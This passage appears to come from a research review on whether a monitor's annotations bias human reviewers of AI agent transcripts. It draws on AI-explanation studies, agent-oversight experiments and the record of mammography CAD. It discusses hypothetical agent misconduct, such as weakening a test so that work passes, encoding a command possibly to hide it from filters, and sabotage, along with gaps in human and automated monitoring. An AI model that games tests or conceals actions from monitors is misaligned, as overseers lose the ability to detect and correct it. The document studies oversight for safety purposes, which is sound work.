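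Raters took longer with every format than without AI help, and the screen warned them in several places that the AI's output could be misleading, so laziness alone does not explain their mistakes. The bonus was much larger than Beck and colleagues' and doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right. It made unaided raters more accurate on the sentences that the model got wrong, but raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

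Practice changed the results more than money did. In a later round, when many raters had already done similar tasks, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with its confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Safety reviewers review transcripts every day, so they may resemble the practised raters more than the new ones. A company that tested its explanations on new staff could find no harm and keep using them after they had begun to lower the staff's accuracy.

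### Quotations from a transcript

A quotation from the web gives a fact-checker new information, but a safety reviewer already has the transcript. Showing the reviewer evidence without a verdict would therefore mean marking passages without labelling them. If the monitor marked steps 136 to 140 without labelling them as concealment, the reviewer would see four failed attempts to write a file followed by an encoded command, and would probably work out the innocent explanation.

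The reviewer might still miss the weakened test at step 61. In the mammogram experiments, even marks without any argument made people overlook what the software had left unmarked. The DeepMind experiments could not detect this kind of harm because raters judged one sentence at a time, not a transcript with 211 other steps to neglect. They support removing the verdict from a mark, but they don't show that a mark without a verdict is safe.

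*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to transcript review because its comparison group had only the source document. Other participants also saw either passages retrieved by software or a language model's explanation. Both aids made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy, but explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, while passages made them accept fewer. When the answer was a list or a summary, accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the document alone. A verdict on a 212-step run is that kind of answer because no single passage can confirm it.

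Specific evidence can also improve an explanation. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing details of the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes earlier work in which users tended to trust text with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. The DeepMind quotations were more reliable than such references because a program had confirmed that each matched the retrieved text word for word.

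### Arguments for both verdicts

A monitor could also present the best case that the encoding was innocent, alongside its case that the encoding was meant to conceal something. The reviewer would then have to choose between the two.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then talked to GPT-3.5 and could revise their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four, but told participants only that it was right most of the time. Before the conversation, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers.

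Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that people would have scored by copying the model. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Because the model was usually right, this made their stated probabilities slightly less accurate.

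Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer this time. Neither can happen with a written explanation on a review screen, because the reviewer can't question it and it doesn't change. A more consistent model would also contradict itself less often when wrong.

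Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared one-sided and two-sided arguments directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Five groups of 25 people judged a model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
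|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that it was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments that it was right and that it was wrong | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this. Overall accuracy was also 60% with the full reasoning, because it led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The groups were also small. The seven-point fall in wrong answers accepted amounts to about seven judgements in a hundred, and the main text has no significance tests.

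People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. A company that asked its reviewers which explanations they liked might therefore choose the most persuasive ones.

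The evidence on longer debates is more favourable but harder to apply. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model argued for opposite claims about science and technology, with three short turns each. People's accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. When a single model argued for one claim and people could question it, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. However, the people who saw debates started with lower accuracy, and the gap between 58% and 49% could be chance at these group sizes. The single model also argued for the false claim in about half of the conversations, so deferring to it could not have helped, whereas a monitor would normally be right more than half the time.

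In the DeepMind experiments, opposing outputs neither helped nor harmed. Jain and colleagues suspect that the raters ignored them because the outputs were twice as long as the next longest format and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, which may explain some of the difference.

The value of a second argument to a safety reviewer would depend on which steps it led them to check. An argument for the agent's innocence would direct them to steps 136 to 139 and make a false confirmation less likely. But both arguments would still be about step 140, and neither would mention the weakened test. Two-sided arguments can correct a wrong judgment about the step the monitor flagged, but they don't help reviewers find problems elsewhere in the transcript.

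### When checking strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia and colleagues' second experiment gave people much more opportunity to catch bad explanations by checking their claims. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate.

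After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, which the researchers introduced partway through, did not prevent the increase. The suggested questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, and experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

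Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim behind it. Checking the monitor's explanation of step 140 could have the same effect. The case for concealment looks stronger as the reviewer confirms that the command is encoded, that encoding can hide commands from filters, and that the agent gave no reason. But all three facts would also be true if the agent had encoded the command to protect its quotation marks, so none of them helps the reviewer decide whether the agent was hiding the command.

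The questions themselves could also be responsible. If the web was misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, people could have become more confident in the wrong answers even without seeing GPT-4's. Ten other people did the research without any AI help and averaged 73%, so GPT-4's answers brought no obvious overall benefit or harm. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment and two did very badly, so it is hard to draw conclusions from such a small group.

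### Judging an agent by its process

Three experiments led by Microsoft researchers used the logs of an AI agent, the material most like a safety transcript. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

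In the first study, people ran tasks themselves with the agent's steps, summaries and screenshots on screen. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

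The second experiment compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited text described the answer and briefly explained how the agent had reached it, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, whether the agent had met them, and what the agent had assumed. Participants found the error in 39% of wrong runs with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification.

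These percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, and each summary came with different tasks, so easier errors could explain the whole difference. People also went back to the original log more often with the specification, and spent longer in total, averaging almost nine minutes compared with six and a half for the others. Some complained that the specification was hard to relate to what the agent had done. This difficulty may have helped if it sent them back to the log.

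In the third experiment, 12 new participants judged runs with and without a specification linked to the full log. They were faster with it, especially when they correctly found an error (230 seconds instead of 271). Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both extra correct judgements came from accepting correct runs. Participants missed the error in 11 of the 24 wrong runs both with and without the linked specification. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their answer with the specification (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The sample is very small and the confidence interval for this difference barely excludes zero, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't establish it.

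Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Judging whether the steps make sense can catch a bad plan, but it is a poor way to catch mistakes in carrying out a good one. For example, looking up the price of a child's ticket is a reasonable step, but a flowchart showing that step looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. Participants also checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

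A plausible explanation may increase confidence without improving accuracy. In a small experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer. It was 49% after they saw the explanation, although their confidence rose.

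Even people reading the log have trouble telling whether an agent really checked its work. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that annotators who judged this from agent logs agreed only a little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent's claim that it has verified something may therefore persuade a reviewer who has no good way to test it.

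Language models can react in the opposite way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models review restaurant recommendations against customers' reviews. Some recommendations came with an increasingly detailed account of how another AI had supposedly checked them. The models almost never missed an error, partly because the review that exposed it was always visible. But when it was unclear which restaurant each review described, they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations that had the most detailed accounts, compared with 39% of those that had none. Two of the five models hardly changed. The study included no human reviewers working on the same material, so the contrast with people is only suggestive. If it holds, an agent's long account of how it checked its work could make some monitors more suspicious while making the human reviewer less suspicious.

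### What a summary leaves out

The aquarium task shows how a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. If a summary gives the prices and the total but omits that one price was an estimate, the reader has no reason to look for the missing source. Participants in the Microsoft experiments wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found, which assumptions it had made and which other sources it could have used. A list of completed actions doesn't normally include this information.

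A specification can help, but only if its contents are right. In the third experiment, the researchers prepared the summaries by hand from the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning was wrong about a requirement having been met, the screen still showed a green tick beside the requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. A monitor that summarises an agent's run could likewise pass on a mistake if it treats the agent's description of a step as a record of what happened.

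*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, argues that human checks are limited by what the person can see. It cites an experiment in which people gave feedback on a coding agent's visible output but could not see its code. The agent never fully completed a task, because the faults were in parts that the feedback could not identify. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the summary "the agent fixed the failing test" cannot tell from it whether the agent repaired the payment software or weakened the test.

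Applying these results to misconduct requires some caution, because participants in all of the experiments judged whether an answer was correct. When the question is the price of an aquarium pass, the agent's process is only indirect evidence, and a reviewer who distrusts it can look up the price. In a safety review, the reviewer has to judge the process. If the misconduct is in step 61 and the summary leaves that step out, a reviewer who relies on the summary will miss it and has no answer to look up elsewhere. But a safety reviewer is looking for wrongdoing, and may read a tidy account with more suspicion than someone who wants to buy tickets.

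### Confidence scores

The DeepMind result is discouraging for confidence scores. The model's confidence was no higher than 62% on any of the 280 sentences, yet raters who saw these low scores along with the full output still followed the model's wrong verdicts often enough to do worse than people working alone.

Even if a confidence score of 70% is accurate, about three in ten verdicts with that score are wrong, and a reviewer can't tell from the score which ones. According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones among those with the same score.

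The score can also affect people's confidence in their own judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. The difference was small, at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the type of explanation had no measurable effect.

More detailed confidence scores are not necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. Showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, but no better at finding its errors. Showing it for the relations between parts of an answer made people follow fewer links and do fewer web searches. A single score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.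 A monitor that coloured each sentence of its explanation by certainty might similarly lead reviewers to check the colours instead of the transcript.

People often treat a confidence score as the chance that the AI is right, according to earlier research cited in *Learning to Trust* (2026). For a monitor, that reading can be badly wrong even if its developers have tested the scores. Suppose they calibrate the monitor on a test set in which half of the transcripts contain a problem, so that 80% of those scored at 80% do. That score is then four times as common among problems as among harmless cases. Now suppose the monitor distinguishes problems from harmless cases equally well in a set where only 3% of transcripts contain a problem. For a transcript with the same score, the odds of a real problem are 4 × (3 ÷ 97), or about 0.12, which is a chance of about 11%. A reviewer who takes "80%" at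 face value will overestimate that chance about sevenfold.

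## Whether computer aids helped or harmed in clinical practice

Some experiments plant errors in an aid's output, but in a clinic the error rate depends on the aid's accuracy. The 32-point drop in sensitivity on unmarked cancers in the Nottingham experiment would do serious harm with software that misses half of all cancers, but little with software that misses one in fifty. Breast screening has the best record from practice, because clinics have used computer aids there since 1998 and the cancers that readers missed later appear in cancer registries.

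### Early hopes for CAD

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and early estimates of its benefits were high. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, describes a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses. That would have cut the miss rate to about 5%, but only if radiologists acted on every correct mark and still found every cancer they would have found alone.

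The first results from patients were more modest but still encouraging. In Freer and Ulissey's study of 12,860 patients, CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes studies in which a radiologist records a verdict without CAD and then immediately records another with it. This design can show how many more cancers radiologists find with CAD's marks, but it can hardly detect cancers missed because of CAD, since few radiologists will withdraw a cancer they reported a minute ago. And if they read the unmarked image less carefully because they know that marks are coming, the cancers they overlook are missing from both verdicts.

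The FDA also requires radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before they see the CAD marks, and radiologists are not supposed to disregard their own findings because CAD left them unmarked. If all radiologists followed these rules and read as carefully as they did before CAD, missing marks would do no harm.

A laboratory experiment from 2003 suggested that the extra cancers might come with more false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after a negative screening result. With CAD, the radiologists found 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the other women instead of 17%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5 both with and without CAD. The software had lowered the radiologists' cut-off for recall by about 0.25, and they could have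 found as many extra cancers without it by recalling women more readily.

### What happened in American clinics

Higher insurance payments helped CAD spread. In 2001, radiologists in the United States used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

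The first large study of ordinary practice appeared in 2007. It used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammograms to cancer registries, and covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities. Seven of the facilities had introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002:

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Healthy women cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
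| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity could be chance, since only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, but the fall in specificity was too large to be chance. Again, d′ barely changed (2.15 before and 2.13 after), so the radiologists had mostly become more willing to recall women. The researchers estimated that CAD caused about 157 recalls for each additional cancer it found. Their comparison across all 43 facilities was even less favourable to CAD, as the AUC was 0.87 with CAD and 0.92 without it. A lower cut-off for recall can't explain that gap, though unmeasured differences between the facilities might.

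Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without CAD, using 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was significant, and excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. The study addresses two possible objections to the earlier one, that it covered old film mammograms and that its radiologists were still learning to use the software.

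More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, while their specificity hardly differed. Many had read both ways because they worked at more than one site. Comparing each radiologist's results with and without CAD removes the effect of differences in skill between them, which neither of the other comparisons could do completely.

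However, it doesn't remove differences between the patients, and clinics may have used CAD more for difficult cases. These radiologists also read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those as in all the mammograms read without CAD, they included about 225 cancers, and the 6.3-point gap corresponds to roughly 14 of them. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. They connect it with earlier evidence that radiologists overlook visible lesions more often when CAD fails to mark them.

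By 2016, more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year, with no established benefit to women.

### Correct marks that radiologists ignored

The results were disappointing partly because the marks prevented far fewer misses than the early estimates assumed. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) gave eight radiologists 300 old mammograms, including 66 from women whose cancers had been missed in the clinic. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and their recalls rose by a similar proportion. They ignored 71% of the correct marks. This figure presumably covers only cancers they had also missed unaided, since they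 could hardly have found 64% of the cancers if they had dismissed most of the correct marks.

CAD also made about 600 false marks, and the radiologists rightly ignored most of them. In ordinary screening, a mark is much less likely to be correct. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view of CAD, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer. The volunteers in the earlier experiments kept responding to red boxes that were mostly wrong, but unlike the radiologists, they had not spent years learning how rarely the marks were right.

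Radiologists may therefore have trusted CAD too little when it marked a cancer and too much when it didn't. The same person can make both mistakes, because dismissing a mark takes a deliberate judgement about one spot, while a missing mark affects the reading without being noticed. Together, these mistakes would produce small gains on marked cancers and larger losses on unmarked ones.

Even so, an aid that doesn't improve a reader's accuracy may replace a second reader. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a large British trial, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues compared this with one reader using CAD and found virtually the same detection rates (*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, 2008). The American studies compared reading with and without CAD, so their results don't conflict with the British one.

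### The Swedish trial

Newer software uses deep learning, and its strongest test so far is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

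The AI did more than mark suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe its role in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. It gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score, and the score determined what happened next:

| Risk score | Radiologists reading | Marks on the image |
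|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | None |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes, hidden at first |
| 10 | Two | Yes, hidden at first |

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of the reading. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they limited marks to scores of 8 and above to avoid disturbing the readers and adding false alarms.

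The radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, which was almost the same size, and the AI group required 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add the interval cancers that doctors diagnosed within about two years of a negative screening result. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sensitivity was therefore 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

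The radiologists found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, so, unlike the older CAD results, this improvement can't be explained by a lower cut-off for recall. The signal detection measure d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0 for the whole procedure.

The size of the improvement is harder to determine, because the two percentages have different denominators. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, though random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal. The control group probably had slow-growing cancers that the radiologists missed and that had not yet caused symptoms, in which case 73.8% is too high. If both groups had 420 cancers, the control group's radiologists found only 62%.

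However, only 11 fewer cancers surfaced between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 76 extra cancers would have been found later, and some perhaps never. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

It is unclear how much of this came from the marks, because the trial tested them together with the visible risk scores, the instruction to recall the top 1% and the decision to use second readings for high-risk examinations. An AI can also add detections without influencing the first readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading. High-scoring examinations went to a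 joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared them.

### The break-even point

A simple formula can reconcile the bias in the laboratory with the benefit in Sweden. Let s be the share of real problems that the aid marks. On those, it raises the share that people find by g percentage points. On the problems it misses, it lowers the share that people find by l points. Overall, then,

change in sensitivity = s·g − (1 − s)·l

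An aid's gains and losses cancel out when s = l ÷ (g + l), where s is the share of problems it marks, g is the gain in detection on those problems, and l is the loss on the problems it leaves unmarked. With the Nottingham loss of 32 points and an assumed gain of 10, the aid must mark 32 ÷ 42, or 76%, of problems to offset the loss.

The assumed gain is close to what Nishikawa's results imply. His radiologists missed 42% of the cancers unaided and ignored 71% of the correct marks. If the aid marked easy and hard-to-see cancers equally often, accepting the other 29% of correct marks would have raised their detection rate for marked cancers by about 12 percentage points. The gain would be smaller in everyday screening, where a radiologist who already finds 85% of cancers and accepts the same share of correct marks would gain only about 4 points.

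The loss is at least as uncertain. An earlier estimate attributed only 12 of the 32 points in Nottingham to the missing marks themselves. The break-even point depends heavily on both numbers:

| Gain on marked problems | Loss on unmarked problems | Share the aid must mark to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 12 points | 55% |
| 10 points | 32 points | 76% |
| 4 points | 32 points | 89% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report that, in the mammogram set where half the women had cancer, radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. The AI alone flagged 261 of the 379 cancers, or 69%. If all the gains were on flagged cancers and all the losses were on the other 118, then g is 16 ÷ 261, or 6.1 points, and l is 39 ÷ 118, or 33.1 points, very close to the Nottingham figure. The AI would have needed to flag about 84% of the cancers, rather than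 69%, for the gains to equal the losses. The formula leaves out false alarms, which the AI reduced in this set, so a company would need a second calculation for them.

For the Swedish trial, Lång and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening and to 45% of interval cancers. Applying those rates to the control group's 262 screen-detected and 93 interval cancers gives an overall s of about 77%, almost exactly the break-even point for a gain of 10 and a loss of 32. At that value, the formula predicts almost no change in sensitivity, but sensitivity rose by at least 6.7 points in the trial.

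So the gain was probably larger than 10 points, or the loss smaller than 32, or both. Marks also appeared at scores of 8 and 9, so 77% underestimates the share of cancers marked. The readers searched the image before turning on the marks, which may have limited the loss. The formula covers only how an aid affects a person's reading, but the trial also changed how many people read each examination.

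### A gain for most problems and a loss for some

Reviewers who gain 10 points of sensitivity on marked problems and lose 32 on unmarked ones would lose 11 points overall with a monitor that marks half of all problems, but gain 7.9 with one that marks 95%. They are equally biased in both cases, but the second monitor leaves fewer problems unmarked.

A successful trial therefore doesn't rule out strong automation bias. A company also can't assume that the loss will stay at 32 points as its monitor improves, because reviewers will then have more reason to trust a missing mark. If the monitor marks 95% of problems, reviewers could lose 80 points on the other 5% and still do 5.5 points better overall.

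The average can also conceal a whole category of problems that reviewers now miss more often. Imagine 1,000 problems in agent transcripts, of which 900 are ordinary reward hacking and 100 are weakened tests like the one at step 61. The monitor marks 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Unaided reviewers would find 70% of each:

| Type of problem | Found without the monitor's marks | Found with them |
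|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward hacking (900) | 630 | 701 |
| Weakened tests (100) | 70 | 46 |
| All problems (1,000) | 700 | 747 |

The monitor marks 87.5% of all problems, well above the break-even point, and total detection improves by almost 5 points. But reviewers now miss more than half of the weakened tests, up from 30%. The harm is greatest for problems that people easily find on their own and the monitor seldom marks. A missing mark does little harm when people would have missed nearly all such problems anyway, as is probably true of many interval cancers.

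Something similar may have happened with the older CAD. In the 2007 study, the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, but the mix did. Detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000, while detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, rose from 1.17 to 1.57. Neither change was significant, but the increase in the proportion of early cancers narrowly was. Lehman and colleagues found slightly fewer invasive cancers with CAD and significantly more of the early form. The software was especially good at marking calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that often accompany the early form. Among the lesions it missed, the ones radiologists were more likely to let pass had no calcifications.

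Other explanations are possible, including differences between the women screened, but a clinic that counted only the total would have had no reason to look for an explanation. In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues checked several subgroups and found that sensitivity rose at all ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers in situ. These subgroups were defined by the patient or the tumour, not by the AI's risk score. To find out whether radiologists had become worse at spotting cancers that the AI missed, the researchers would have to run the software on the control group's mammograms after the fact and compare the AI and control groups on cancers with low risk scores.

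## How transcript review differs from reading scans

No published experiment seems to have compared how people audit AI transcripts for misconduct with and without a monitor's annotations. The evidence has to come from the clinical results instead, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. All three differ between a hospital and an AI company.

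AI companies publish little about their reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors on synthetic attacks, transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* asks companies to report how often human reviewers escalate the attacks that reach them. That figure would be useful, but it would not show whether annotations bias reviewers unless other reviewers read the same transcripts without them.

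### The nearest thing to a direct test

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, come closest. They recruited people online and showed them transcripts in which an AI assistant might be sabotaging an office task, steering a user towards a suspicious link or defending a false answer. Participants judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Some answered unaided, and others first saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini gave as most likely, each with a short explanation.

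Only 17 of the 122 questions in the comparison were about AI transcripts. The rest tested knowledge, fact-checking and reasoning. The published percentages imply that people gave 26 correct answers out of 51 on the transcript questions unaided and 35 with the suggestions. GPT-5-mini's own answer was wrong on just three of the transcripts, which is too few to measure how often it misled people. The display also showed the two most likely answers, which for a yes-or-no question would normally be yes and no, whereas a monitor gives a single verdict.

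Xu and colleagues do report overreliance, but across all 122 questions taken together. Where GPT-5-mini was right, its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, people who saw the suggestions did no worse than unaided people (24.6% against 19.3%, a difference that could be chance). The researchers list AI highlighting of suspicious passages, the equivalent of the mark on step 140, as future work.

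A much smaller trial found a large benefit. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) planted errors in a paper about an AI agent's research and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the agent's records and an AI auditor they could question, and found an average of 3.5 each. The trial can't separate the auditor's contribution from that of the records, and it did not measure whether reviewers overlooked errors because the auditor hadn't raised them.

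*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested an AI model as the reviewer. A false claim about the result of an earlier screening could change the model's verdict, even when the model could inspect the evidence itself. This matters for systems like OpenAI's, where several automated layers assess a case before a person does. If each layer sees the previous one's conclusion, later layers could repeat an early mistake, and the human reviewer would then see several models that appear to agree.

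### No biopsy for misconduct

Transcript review has no equivalent of a biopsy, which can establish whether a mark on a mammogram was cancer. When an agent weakens a test, for example, experts disagree about whether it was cheating or making a clumsy repair. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), professional penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission, judged whether each of 4,897 actions by AI agents went beyond what the user had authorised. The kappa for their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

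In *ScopeBench* (2026), five people judged 100 whole transcripts of the same kind and were unanimous on 68. An AI judge gave the same verdict on 67 of those. It flagged 9 of the 26 transcripts that the majority had cleared, but at least one person had also flagged 8 of those 9. The published counts imply that it flagged 8 of the 15 transcripts that a divided panel had cleared, and only 1 of the 11 that everyone had cleared. Many of a monitor's apparent false alarms may therefore be transcripts that some competent reviewers would also have flagged.

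A label probably sways reviewers more when its claim is partly a matter of judgement, because they can't easily refute it. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study likewise caught far fewer misapplied rules than wrong digits, though perhaps only because the rules were hard.

How far people agree depends a great deal on the question:

- For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators sorted single steps into four fixed categories and reached a kappa of 0.84.
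- For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators judged whether a phone agent had succeeded at its task. Pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.
- On whether an agent had really verified its work, the kappa mentioned earlier was only 0.29.

A label such as "ran an encoded command" should therefore bias reviewers less than "concealed its actions".

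Researchers also define misconduct differently. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts an attempt to exploit a scoring system as a positive case even if the attempt fails. Xu and colleagues classed a sabotage transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its harmful task. Reviewers without a clear definition may adopt the monitor's. Their standards can also change as they work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result shifted while they supervised an agent, and one participant noticed an error but decided it was acceptable.

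Reviewers may also trust annotations too little. A label like "circumventing restrictions" is an accusation, and people may be reluctant to accept accusations from a machine. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports one lie-detection experiment in which people who saw an accurate model's predictions reached an AUC of 0.76, well below the model's own 0.90. With a poor model's predictions, they scored 0.57. People followed the model to some extent in both cases, but they relied too little on the accurate one.

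Transcript review also differs less from reading scans than it first appears to. The BI-RADS categories in the best-known mammogram experiment are expert judgements too, and a biopsy cannot show which of two neighbouring categories a radiologist should have chosen.

### Hours of reading

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 agent runs on cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading 10,000 words takes about 42 minutes. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers checking industrial agents spent 8 to 12 minutes on each transcript. Even at ten minutes each, one person would need 1,065 hours to review the 6,390 runs. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it infeasible to search every transcript for cheating by hand and used AI reviewers to help.

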